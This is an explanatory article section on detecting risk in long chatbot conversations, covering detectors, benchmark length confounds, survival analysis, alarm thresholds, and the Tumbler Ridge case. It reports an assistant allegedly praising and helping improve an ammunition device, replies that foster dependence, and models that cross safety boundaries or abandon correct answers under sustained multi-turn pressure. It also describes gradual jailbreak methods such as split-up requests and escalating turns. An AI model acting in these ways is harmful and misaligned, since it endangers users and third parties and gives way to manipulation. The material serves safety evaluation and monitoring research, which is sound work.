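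Mishra and colleagues then trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals. At every turn it takes in the three signals and five other numbers, such as the length of the reply and the score from an existing turn-level filter. Its AUROC on the original artificial sessions was 0.993. After a language model reworded the templates behind the sessions, the researchers retrained and retested the network on the new versions. The AUROC fell to 0.829, because part of the first result had come from recognising particular wording.

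CRA-Net, trained only on artificial sessions, scored 0.919 on the three-turn sessions, which include 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless chats. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. The simple fusion scored 0.063, which means it rated nearly every harmless chat as riskier than nearly every attack.

The 0.919 is encouraging but probably overstates CRA-Net's performance. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so a detector could have gained something from differences in style. Good ranking also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm threshold. At the threshold chosen on artificial sessions, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of the harmless chats. It also performs poorly on new kinds of attack. When it was trained on four other types of attack but not on split-up requests, its AUROC on split-up requests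 was 0.34.

No session in these tests had more than eight turns, so the system is untested on histories of months, where each signal would have problems. S₁ measures drift from the opening topic, which almost everyone leaves within three months. It would rate a pancake recipe as a greater drift than a question about Nora's partner's gym, because the recipe is further from her first letter to him. S₂ divides by the possible total for everyone mentioned, so if the replies also contained the bare names of 39 other people, the 0.40 for her partner would shrink to about 0.01. S₃ covers only the last six turns, perhaps ten minutes of a relationship.

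The method also slows down as the history grows. Computing the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn session. Mishra and colleagues suggest tracking only the riskiest people and letting old details fade, which would reduce both computing time and dilution. But old details are sometimes important, and the researchers acknowledge that a short window can miss somebody who reappears after a long gap.

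### The length trap

The way test data is assembled can make a detector look excellent. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. Its 750 examples of gradual escalation all have three turns, while the 1,050 comparison conversations all have one. Counting turns therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

The simple fusion scored 0.9999 on this collection, but 0.083 when the researchers compared the same 750 conversations with 132 harmless three-turn chats. GPT-4o-mini, which read the text, scored 0.659 on the original collection. That collection rewarded counting, and it penalised reading because many conversations in its comparison group were direct attacks, which a judge that understands them will rate as dangerous.

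This problem is harder to avoid with histories that span months, because length and harm may be correlated, as heavier use and worse outcomes were in the trial by Fang and others. A detector trained on such data could come to use the number of sessions as a sign of danger. It would then score fairly well while wrongly flagging accountants who have long conversations about spreadsheets and missing a user who deteriorates within a week.

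The simplest way to keep length from distorting the score is to use harmful and harmless histories of the same length, as with Nora and her harmless twin. When real data don't allow this, evaluators can report how well length alone separates harmful histories from harmless ones, and compare users only with others who have a similar number of turns. For a long relationship, they should also check the number of sessions and the time since the first one.

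As a countermeasure, CRA-Net also trains a second part of the network to predict the turn number from the network's internal state, and adjusts that state to make the prediction fail. This raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.993 on the original artificial sessions but lowered it from 0.931 to 0.829 on the reworded ones.

### Can judges see a gradual change?

A formula can't fix scores that judges assign inconsistently. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians, each of a single turn in their simulated chats with vulnerable users. Two clinicians rating the same turn for concerning behaviour agreed only moderately (correlation 0.41), and a clinician and the model judge agreed slightly better (0.49). The model judge almost perfectly separated conversations that the researchers had picked as clearly risky or clearly safe (median AUROC 0.98).

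Chen found an even sharper contrast on the lock-in experiment's 0–6 scale, where high scores mean a reply fosters dependence. People's agreement was 0.82 for replies at the ends of the scale and close to zero for those in the middle, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Chen tested whether missing context explained the disagreement between judge models from different families by having them score 84 replies from the middle of the scale with varying amounts of the conversation. Their scores differed by an average of 1.07 points when they saw only the reply, 0.98 when they also saw the user's last message, and 1.06 when they saw the entire history. Neither change was statistically significant.

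Chen's explanation is that the meaning of such replies depends on the user's life. "I'm here with you" is harmless to someone with close friends but may foster dependence in someone with none, and the text doesn't show which of them is reading it. This is plausible, but 84 replies and a few model judges are too little evidence to establish it. The near-zero agreement among people is also partly due to how agreement is calculated. The statistic compares the raters' disagreement with the spread of the ratings. When every reply scores between 2 and 4, the spread is small, so a one-point disagreement, which would hardly matter across the full scale, can bring the statistic down to zero.

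Under both explanations, gradual change is hard to detect because the scores stay in the middle of the scale for most of that time. If an assistant moves from 1 to 5 over three months, judges will probably agree about the first and last weeks but disagree about most of the weeks when a warning would have been useful. A longer transcript may not resolve the disagreement.

Averages over many replies can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose a judge's errors are random, with a typical size of one point. The difference between two monthly averages of 100 replies each then has a standard error of about 0.14, small enough to reveal a shift of half a point. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent error, such as scoring growing warmth as growing dependence. An evaluator can check for this by removing the dates, mixing the replies from both months and giving them to two different judges. The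 judges need to agree on the size of the change, even if they disagree about single replies.

Simple counts also help. In Chen's experiment, the rate at which the assistant referred users to other people showed the same contrast as the judge's scores, and measuring it didn't require a judge. For the middle of the scale, Chen recommends giving users a validated questionnaire.

### How long until something fails?

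To compare two assistants, testers can measure how long each lasts before its first failure, but some records end before any failure occurs. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a treatment, because some patients leave the study early. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the event hadn't happened when observation stopped and nobody knows what happened later.

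Suppose that testers simulate 100 relationships. Ten fail by session 10, and another ten end there without a failure. Of the remaining 80, 16 fail by session 30. Dividing the 26 failures by 100 gives 26%, which treats the ten that ended early as if they had stayed safe until session 30. Leaving them out gives 26 out of 90, or 29%, which ignores the ten sessions they did survive. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard solution, multiplies the shares that survive each stage:

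S = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 16/80) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The estimated failure rate is therefore 28%. In effect, the method assumes that the ten unfinished relationships would have failed at the same 20% rate as the 80 that continued, adding two failures to the 26. The assumption is reasonable if those ten ended for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on computing time. If simulated users left because the conversations were going badly, the true rate could be as high as 36%.

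*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) uses an example of three people to show how an incomplete case can still provide information. One person has the event after five years, another has it after ten, and the third drops out after eight, before having the event. The first person therefore had the event before the third could have, but the order of the second and third is unknown.

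The hazard is the chance that a relationship that has been safe so far fails at a given session. In the invented example, the hazard is about 1.1% per session in both stages. The share that fails is higher in the second stage (20%, compared with 10% in the first) because that stage is twice as long. Testers who want to know whether an assistant gets worse with time should look at the hazard, because the total share of relationships that have failed can only go up.

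Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, though over turns rather than months. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a training method for models that handle both images and text, uses the Kaplan–Meier formula and counts the first reply with a safety score below 2 as the failure. It treats dialogues still safe after ten turns as censored.

*One Battle After Another* (2025) plots how many dialogues survive up to 50 turns in a test of following instructions. MiniMax-M2 kept up with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at first, so a ten-turn test would have ranked it among the best, but it dropped sharply after ten turns and was level with the weaker models by turn 15.

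Ignoring censored cases, those that end without a failure, can reverse a comparison. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated psychiatric patients. They recorded the first turn at which a model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that nothing could go wrong, and averaged it over only the conversations in which a model did so. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials in which agents could take a small reward or wait up to 20 steps for a larger one. They use a fairer average, which counts a run that never fails as lasting the full 20 steps. The last column applies this rule to the patient conversations.

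| Model | Conversations with a breach | Average turn of the breach | Average with unbreached conversations counted as 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.7 | 11.2 |

Grok-3 failed least often, but in the third column it looks like the quickest to fail. When safe conversations are included, it ties for the longest average. These figures come from patients who followed a fixed plan of escalation. When the patients adapted to each reply, breaches came at turn 4.6 on average instead of 9.2. That comparison is sound because the overall breach rate was almost the same (88% and 87%).

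*TAF-MED* (2026) is a three-message test with users who say they intend to treat themselves. Its collapse rate counts later failures only among conversations that began with a safe reply, so it excludes cases where the safeguard was missing from the start. But a model that fails many scenarios on its first reply may have only the easier ones left, which can make its collapse rate look better than it should. The study therefore reports how many conversations each model's rate is based on.

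First-failure analysis also ignores everything after the first failure, so an assistant that slips once and recovers gets the same result as one that never recovers. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* measures the share of safe replies at every point, including after a failure. Each of three open models talked with a copy of itself that kept pursuing a harmful request. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but only 15–44% were safe by about the fiftieth. The decline continued even as the copy's messages became milder. The percentages don't describe ordinary users, because one classifier labelled every reply and the pressure never stopped, but a curve of first failures would not have shown how rarely the models recovered.

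A survival curve can also produce a running score for one conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied nine models that had given a correct answer and then faced up to eight attempts to talk them out of it. At each turn *t*, they estimated the chance of a failure within the next two turns,

Risk(t) = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t),

from features such as how abruptly the user's messages changed subject. On 140 test conversations, this score gave a warning before the failure in 76% of those that failed, with a median lead of two turns. It also raised an alert in 19% of those that didn't fail.

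Li, Krishnan and Padman found that abrupt changes of subject predicted failure, but that more total change since the start of a conversation appeared to protect the models. They interpret the second finding as adaptation, but it should be treated with caution. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total change failed soonest, at a median of 4.2 turns, which suggests the opposite. Total change also grows with every turn a conversation survives, so it can look protective just because longer conversations have more time to accumulate it.

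## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

An alarm threshold is the score at which somebody has to act, and the right threshold depends first on how rare the danger is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and the October 2025 figures appear to be the latest. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million people a week if the share has stayed the same.

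OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly as its definitions and methods improve. The estimates also count everyone who shows signs of danger, and most of those people will not attempt suicide that week. OpenAI gave no estimate for users who might hurt someone else, so there is no comparable base rate for users like Nora.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk. A detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). It flags 1,350 users who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are at risk, is 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12%.

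| Users at risk | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | At-risk users flagged, per million users | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.15% | 45% | 5% | 675 | 49,925 | 1.3% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Catching every at-risk user would raise the share of flagged users who are actually at risk from 12% to only 13%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to 57%. When a danger is rare, most of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms because it would otherwise miss too many real cases.

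The third row is closer to what medical researchers achieve when they predict suicide. According to the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, these algorithms generally have a sensitivity below 50% and a false-positive rate below 10%. Predicting a future suicide attempt from health records is harder than noticing that someone is writing about suicide now, so a chat detector could do better. But the downsides of an alarm should be weighed against the chance of harm, which makes the chat detector's task harder too.

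### A year of weekly checks

A detector that runs every week has 52 chances a year to make a mistake about the same person. If it wrongly flags 1% of users each week and its errors are independent, the share of never-at-risk users whom it flags at least once in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² = 41%.

That is more than 400,000 of the million users. To hold the yearly figure to 1%, the weekly rate would have to be 1 − 0.99^(1/52), or about 0.019%, which is one user in 5,200.

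Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist who writes about suicide may trigger the detector every week, while someone who uses the assistant for spreadsheets never does. If the same 1% of users caused all the false alarms, the yearly figure would still be 1%. If half of each week's false alarms came from the same 0.5% of users and the rest fell at random, it would be about 23%. Correlated errors therefore affect fewer users, but some of them get a false alarm every week.

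Correlated errors also make a second alarm less informative. If a user triggers the detector two weeks in a row and the errors are independent, the second alarm raises the chance that the user is at risk from 12% to 92%, assuming the risk lasts both weeks. If the detector flags the same users every week, both correctly and incorrectly, the chance stays at 12%. An evaluator has to measure how correlated the errors are on real histories before treating repeated alarms as confirmation.

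A developer can avoid assumptions about independence by calibrating the threshold on whole histories. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any point in it. The developer collects *n* safe sequences, tries out thresholds and picks the most sensitive one for which

[n / (n + 1)] · R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

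where R is the share of the safe sequences with an alarm and ε is the rate the developer will tolerate. With 999 safe year-long histories and ε = 1%, up to nine may contain an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 1% on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. A stricter version limits the chance that this particular set was misleading. At 95% confidence it would allow only three or four alarms in the 999 histories.

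Schirmer and colleagues tested this on chats in which people deliberately attacked a model. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations because the safety model supplying the scores was not good enough. The false-alarm limit is guaranteed only if future users resemble those in the calibration set and have equally long histories. A threshold set on three-month histories would produce too many false alarms over a year.

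### An alarm that adds up small excesses

The running excess in Nora's table of weekly scores, a cumulative sum, becomes an alarm once it has a limit *h*. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. With x_t for this week's count of worrying messages, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t ≥ h.

Suppose a filter flags a user's messages for self-harm 2, 3, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13 and 18 times in eight successive weeks. With k = 5 and h = 10, the sum changes as follows.

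| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Running sum S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 26 |

The alarm goes off in week 7, one week earlier than an alarm set at 15 flagged messages in a single week. The running sum was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the rise began in week 5.

After an isolated bad week, the sum falls back to zero. If a user has 12 flagged messages one week and two in each week after that, the sum goes to 7, then 4, 1 and 0, and no alarm sounds. A single week with 15 or more flagged messages still triggers the alarm immediately, since 15 − 5 = 10. This alarm therefore never sounds later than the single-week limit of 15 would, but it also produces at least as many false alarms.

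Alarm rules should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that ordinary users average three flagged messages a week and that the counts vary at random (a Poisson distribution). Among a million such users, the cumulative sum would raise about 20 false alarms a week and the single-week limit of 15 less than one. A single-week limit of 13 would raise about 16, and it would also have caught the user in week 7. The cumulative sum's one-week advantage in the example therefore comes mostly from comparing it with a limit that allows far fewer false alarms. The cumulative sum does much better when the rise is moderate and lasts. If the weekly count rose to eight and stayed there, the sum would reach 12 in the fourth week, but the count would never reach a limit of 13.

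The value of *k* should depend on the change that the developer wants to catch. For random counts that rise from an average of μ₀ to μ₁, the best value is

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁ / μ₀),

which is 5.1 for a rise from three to eight. A higher *h* makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset (2026)*, which applies the method to invented facts in a model's output, explains that no detector can beat a certain minimum delay at a given false-alarm rate, and that Page's method approaches this minimum as false alarms become rare. The minimum is roughly

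ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average time between false alarms and D measures how much evidence one week provides once the change has happened. For the rise from three to eight, D is 2.85 and γ is about 49,000 weeks per user, which gives 3.8 weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about 0.8 weeks.

These figures assume that the developer knows the distribution of the counts before and after the change. In the study of invented facts, a version that used a poorly fitting distribution took 41 tokens to react, far longer than the minimum. Nobody has established the right distribution for users approaching a crisis. In practice, flagged messages also cluster (one bad evening can produce 15), so false alarms would be more common than calculated. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for alarms of this kind on deployed systems, but stresses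 that each exchange depends on earlier ones, so the standard formulas may need adjusting.

Researchers have started to use cumulative sums on conversations. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds up risk scores over chats in which a user gradually pushes a model towards a forbidden answer. With the cumulative sum, the detector had a false-positive rate of 7.9%, compared with 13.8% without it. But it also caught fewer attacks (88.7% instead of 93.8%) and warned later (1.11 turns before the attack succeeded, instead of 1.49). *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses a cumulative sum within a single prompt, to detect sustained rises in the text's unpredictability while ignoring brief spikes. Neither study followed a user for weeks.

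### What each mistake costs

A threshold also has to reflect what happens after the alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the user will come to harm or cause it. Acting when there was no danger costs C(false alarm), and failing to act when there was danger costs C(miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) · C(false alarm), and the expected cost of doing nothing is p · C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

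p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. This might suit a gentle response, such as asking how the user is doing. A mistaken drastic response can do serious harm, and if that harm is as bad as a miss, the threshold is 50%. One user can therefore be above the threshold for a gentle response and far below the one for a drastic response, which is a good reason to have several thresholds.

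C(miss) should include only the harm that the response would have prevented. If a miss does 50 units of harm but the response works one time in five, acting prevents 10 units on average, and the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. For a risk like Nora's, a false alarm harms her, while most of the harm from a miss falls on her former partner, who has no say in how the two are weighted.

The 12% from the first example is the chance that a flagged user shows signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it should not be compared directly with these thresholds. If one in a hundred users with such signs would attempt suicide in the period that matters, a flagged user's chance of an attempt is about 0.12%. Acting then makes sense only if a miss is more than about 800 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible when the alternatives are a death and an unnecessary question, but much less so when the response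 is intrusive. The 12% is also an average over everyone flagged, so users just above the cut-off have a lower risk.

Health economists have calculated such thresholds for suicide prevention in American primary care. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports that, at a false-positive rate of 5%, a safety plan with follow-up phone calls is cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, is 1.7%. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* rounds these to 1% and 2%, and notes that 2% is similar to the thresholds used to prevent other rare outcomes with a high cost. Follow-up calls can therefore be worthwhile even if 99 out of 100 people who receive them would not have attempted suicide. These figures come from patients in a health system with staff to make the calls,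 so an AI company can't apply them directly.

*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that a low positive predictive value is no reason to reject a detector, and recommends judging it by its net benefit. This is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how much harm it does relative to the good a true alarm does. If the 1,500 users in the first example were the ones who would come to harm without help, and a false alarm did 1/50 as much harm as a true alarm did good, the detector's net benefit would be 1,350 − 9,985/50, or about 1,150. If the response were so drastic that a false alarm did as much harm as a true alarm did good, the net benefit would be −8,635, and using the detector would do more harm than good.

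A company may not have enough staff to review every flag at the threshold chosen by the cost calculation. At 11,335 flags per million users, 900 million users would produce about 10 million flags a week. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need more than 42,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the messages. Health systems also choose thresholds partly by capacity, according to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, for example by offering help to the 1% or 5% of patients with the highest scores. This controls the workload, but patients just below the cut-off may also need help.

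A second check can bring a few cases above the higher thresholds. Suppose reviewers correctly forward 95% of the 1,350 users who show signs and mistakenly forward 5% of the other 9,985. That leaves about 1,280 true cases and 500 false ones, so 72% of the forwarded cases are correct. The gain is smaller if the messages that misled the software also mislead the reviewers. For its most intrusive alerts, ChatGPT already uses automated detection followed by trained reviewers, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. For alerts to parents, HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI expects occasional false alarms and would rather send an alert than stay silent. In the formula, this means OpenAI treats a miss as worse than a false alarm.

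### A user's own past as the yardstick

Using the same limits for everybody treats unusual users unfairly. If the novelist averages 12 flagged messages a week, a cumulative sum with *k* = 5 rises by seven each week and triggers an alarm in the second. Setting *k* slightly above the novelist's own average fixes this. But a user who is already in crisis at the first session may also average 12, and setting *k* the same way would suppress that alarm too. The counts can't distinguish between these two users, so a person or an automated system has to read the messages.

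*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning (2026)* shows that a personal baseline can fail badly. It tested several detectors, including cumulative sums, for declines in the quality of a model's reasoning during long conversations. In one experiment, with thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, the best detector caught 6.7% of the changes, hardly better than chance. The decline had begun at the first turn, so the period used to define normal behaviour already included it. One monitor needed 40 turns before it could raise any alarm, but the first planned change came at turn 34.

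New users have no past to compare with. A reasonable starting point is the population average, which gives way to the user's own as evidence accumulates:

baseline = (n · own average + m · population average) / (n + m),

where *n* is the number of weeks observed and *m* sets how slowly the baseline adapts. With m = 8 and a population average of 3, the novelist's baseline would be 6 after four weeks and 10.5 after forty. If it keeps adapting, though, a slow enough deterioration becomes the new normal. The developer can prevent this by leaving out the most recent weeks, or by fixing the baseline once the user has a long enough history.

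A developer can also require both a high absolute score and a large change from the user's own past. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs (2025)*, which monitored 189 commercial model services for unannounced changes, reported a change only if its measure was high in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that service's own running average. This prevents false alarms about services that always vary a lot. As the only rule for people, it would miss anyone who has always been at high risk, because they would never meet the second condition. A change from the user's own past should be enough for a gentle response, and a very high absolute score should be enough by itself for an urgent one.

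### How long evidence should count

A cumulative sum falls slowly after a serious episode. In the example, it stood at 26 in week 8. If the user then recovered and had two flagged messages a week, it would fall by three a week and stay at or above the alarm limit for five more weeks. Capping the sum at 15 would cut this to one week, but a user who relapses after a severe crisis would then look the same as one who relapses after a mild one.

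A developer can also let old evidence fade gradually, as Mishra and colleagues suggest for sensitive details, but the right rate is uncertain. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on how much earlier context ChatGPT's safety summaries should draw on and how long the model should consider it. A developer could use data to decide how much history to keep for each harm, by predicting that harm from the last 4, 12 and 26 weeks and keeping only as much as improves the prediction.

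### A warning that comes in time

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond:

useful warning = time of harm − time of alarm − time needed to respond.

A detector's sensitivity should count only the alarms that arrive early enough to act on. The detector built by Yan and colleagues warned about one turn before the model complied, which is enough for software to refuse the next request but would be no use to a human reviewer. If the user in the example attempted suicide at the end of week 8 and help took three days to arrange, the alarm in week 7 would come in time. Raising *h* from 10 to 20 would delay it to the end of week 8, which would be too late. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that neither the delivery time of ChatGPT's alerts to parents nor the share of missed alerts is public.

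A prediction over a longer period looks more accurate but is less useful for deciding when to act. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* flagged the 5% of discharged patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Period after discharge | Flagged patients who died by suicide | Share of all suicides among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
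| 7 days | 0.19% | 41% |
| 30 days | 0.39% | 37% |
| 90 days | 0.82% | 34% |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 45% |

The positive predictive value grows more than eightfold from the first row to the last, mainly because more deaths occur in six months than in a week. The share of suicides caught hardly changes. Flagged patients' average daily risk was about three times as high in the first week as over the whole six months (0.027% against 0.009%). A company that reported only the 180-day figure would show the highest predictive value but might still act too late. More than 98% of flagged patients did not die by suicide within six months, even though this group's risk is far above that of ordinary users.

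### When the model changes

An update to the assistant can invalidate a threshold even if no user has changed. Suppose a new model asks more often how people feel, and the average number of flagged messages per user rises from three a week to four. With k = 5 and h = 10, weekly false alarms among a million users would rise from about 20 to about 2,400. The increase is so large because the sum now falls by only one in a typical week instead of two, so a few weeks with many flags are more likely to push it past the threshold.

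When a system enters a new regime, Xie recommends suspending the old guarantees and rebuilding them from data collected under the new regime. For a personal baseline, this means comparing Nora's weeks under the new model with other users' weeks under it, at least until she has enough of her own. The developer should keep the old threshold running alongside the new one for a while, because dropping the accumulated sums on the day of an update would erase the warning signs of anyone already getting worse. A change to the detector or its definitions needs the same treatment. OpenAI says such changes may mean that its future measurements are not comparable with its past ones.

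When alarms suddenly jump across many users, an update to the assistant, a news event or a fault in the detector is a more likely cause than the users' individual histories. Thousands of people are unlikely to deteriorate in the same week by coincidence.

### A separate limit for releasing the assistant

The decision to release a model needs its own threshold, because it concerns how often the assistant fails, not how much danger one user is in. A user can cross an alarm threshold even when the assistant does everything right, and the assistant can fail with a user who never shows any sign of risk.

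OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how hard it is to choose a pass mark. The October update raised the share of acceptable replies from 50.7% to 97.6% on the new emotional-reliance test and from 80.5% to 89.0% on instructions for self-harm, but the share fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. The addendum sets no minimum score. A pass mark of 95% would have blocked the update and left users with a model that did much worse on most of these tests. A developer should therefore compare a new model with the one it replaces, separately for each harm, so that a large gain in one doesn't hide a loss in another.

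The comparison doesn't show whether either model is safe enough, because the test scores come from deliberately hard cases. An absolute limit has to start from the number of people affected. Suppose that 1.35 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the developer will accept seriously harmful replies to at most 1,000 of them. The assistant may then fail no more than one in 1,350 of these users (0.074%) in a week. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to simulate about 4,050 independent weeks with realistic users and see no failures.

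The limit should also leave a margin for slow detection after release. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts (2026)* simulated a question-answering model whose questions gradually became too hard for it, with only a few human-labelled answers to check it against. The true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The best monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and a standard one at about step 530. If a developer releases an assistant that only just meets the limit, a small deterioration will put it over, and users will face the excess risk until the monitor raises the alarm.

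## What should happen when a user crosses the threshold?

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations involving gun violence. Employees reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

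OpenAI had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), but contacted them only after the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

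Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province have since brought 41 lawsuits in California (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Plaintiffs claim that two reviewers saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities. British Columbia's suit, filed in September, alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected that advice and that one phone call could have prevented the attack (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). No court has tested these claims. Premier David Eby says that OpenAI walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

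OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss all the suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

On 3 December, a federal judge ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Mother Jones has already reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made and later advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm this, the assistant's replies failed too, whatever the court decides about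 the police not being called.

### What the reviewers had to decide

In the Raine case, according to the family, warnings accumulated and nobody acted on them. At Tumbler Ridge, software flagged the account and people reviewed it. The dispute there is over how much risk the reviewers saw and what action it justified.

OpenAI thought the risk was high enough for a ban but too low for a call to the police. Having two thresholds is reasonable, since a mistaken referral does more harm than a mistaken ban. Requiring the danger to be "imminent" before a referral is harder to defend. Suppose the reviewers had correctly estimated a 5% chance of an attack within a year. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1% in any given week, which nobody would call imminent, although 5% is an extraordinary risk of a mass killing. The attack came about eight months after the ban. A rule that considers only the next few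 days will miss most dangers that take months to develop, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule. According to O'Leary, reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would report the June 2025 account. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. But the standard in its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is still an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the change affects the evidence reviewers need but not the short time horizon.

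It is unclear when the rule changed. In late February, O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the exact timing. If the new criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI already had a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but her case was closed. A company that lowers a threshold should therefore review the cases that fell just below the old one. O'Leary promised periodic reviews of the automated thresholds, but did not promise to review old cases.

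The need for a referral looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. If OpenAI banned 2,000 similar accounts that year and one of those users went on to kill, a rule loose enough to include her would have required OpenAI to report the other 1,999 to the police as well. We also can't tell from the chat logs what the police would have done with a report in June.

### From a careful reply to a call to the police

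The possible responses differ in who learns about the concern and in what a mistake costs the user.

| Response | In use at | Who learns of the concern | Cost to a user flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful replies | OpenAI | Nobody | A vaguer answer |
| Crisis resources | OpenAI | Nobody | An unneeded phone number |
| Ending a chat, or pausing the account | OpenAI | Usually nobody | Hours or days without the assistant |
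| Human review | OpenAI, Anthropic | Company staff | A stranger reads private messages |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | OpenAI | Family or a friend | Conflict, or a secret revealed |
| Account closure | OpenAI, Anthropic | Company staff | Loss of the assistant and its history |
| Police referral | OpenAI, Anthropic | The police | A police visit, possibly an arrest |

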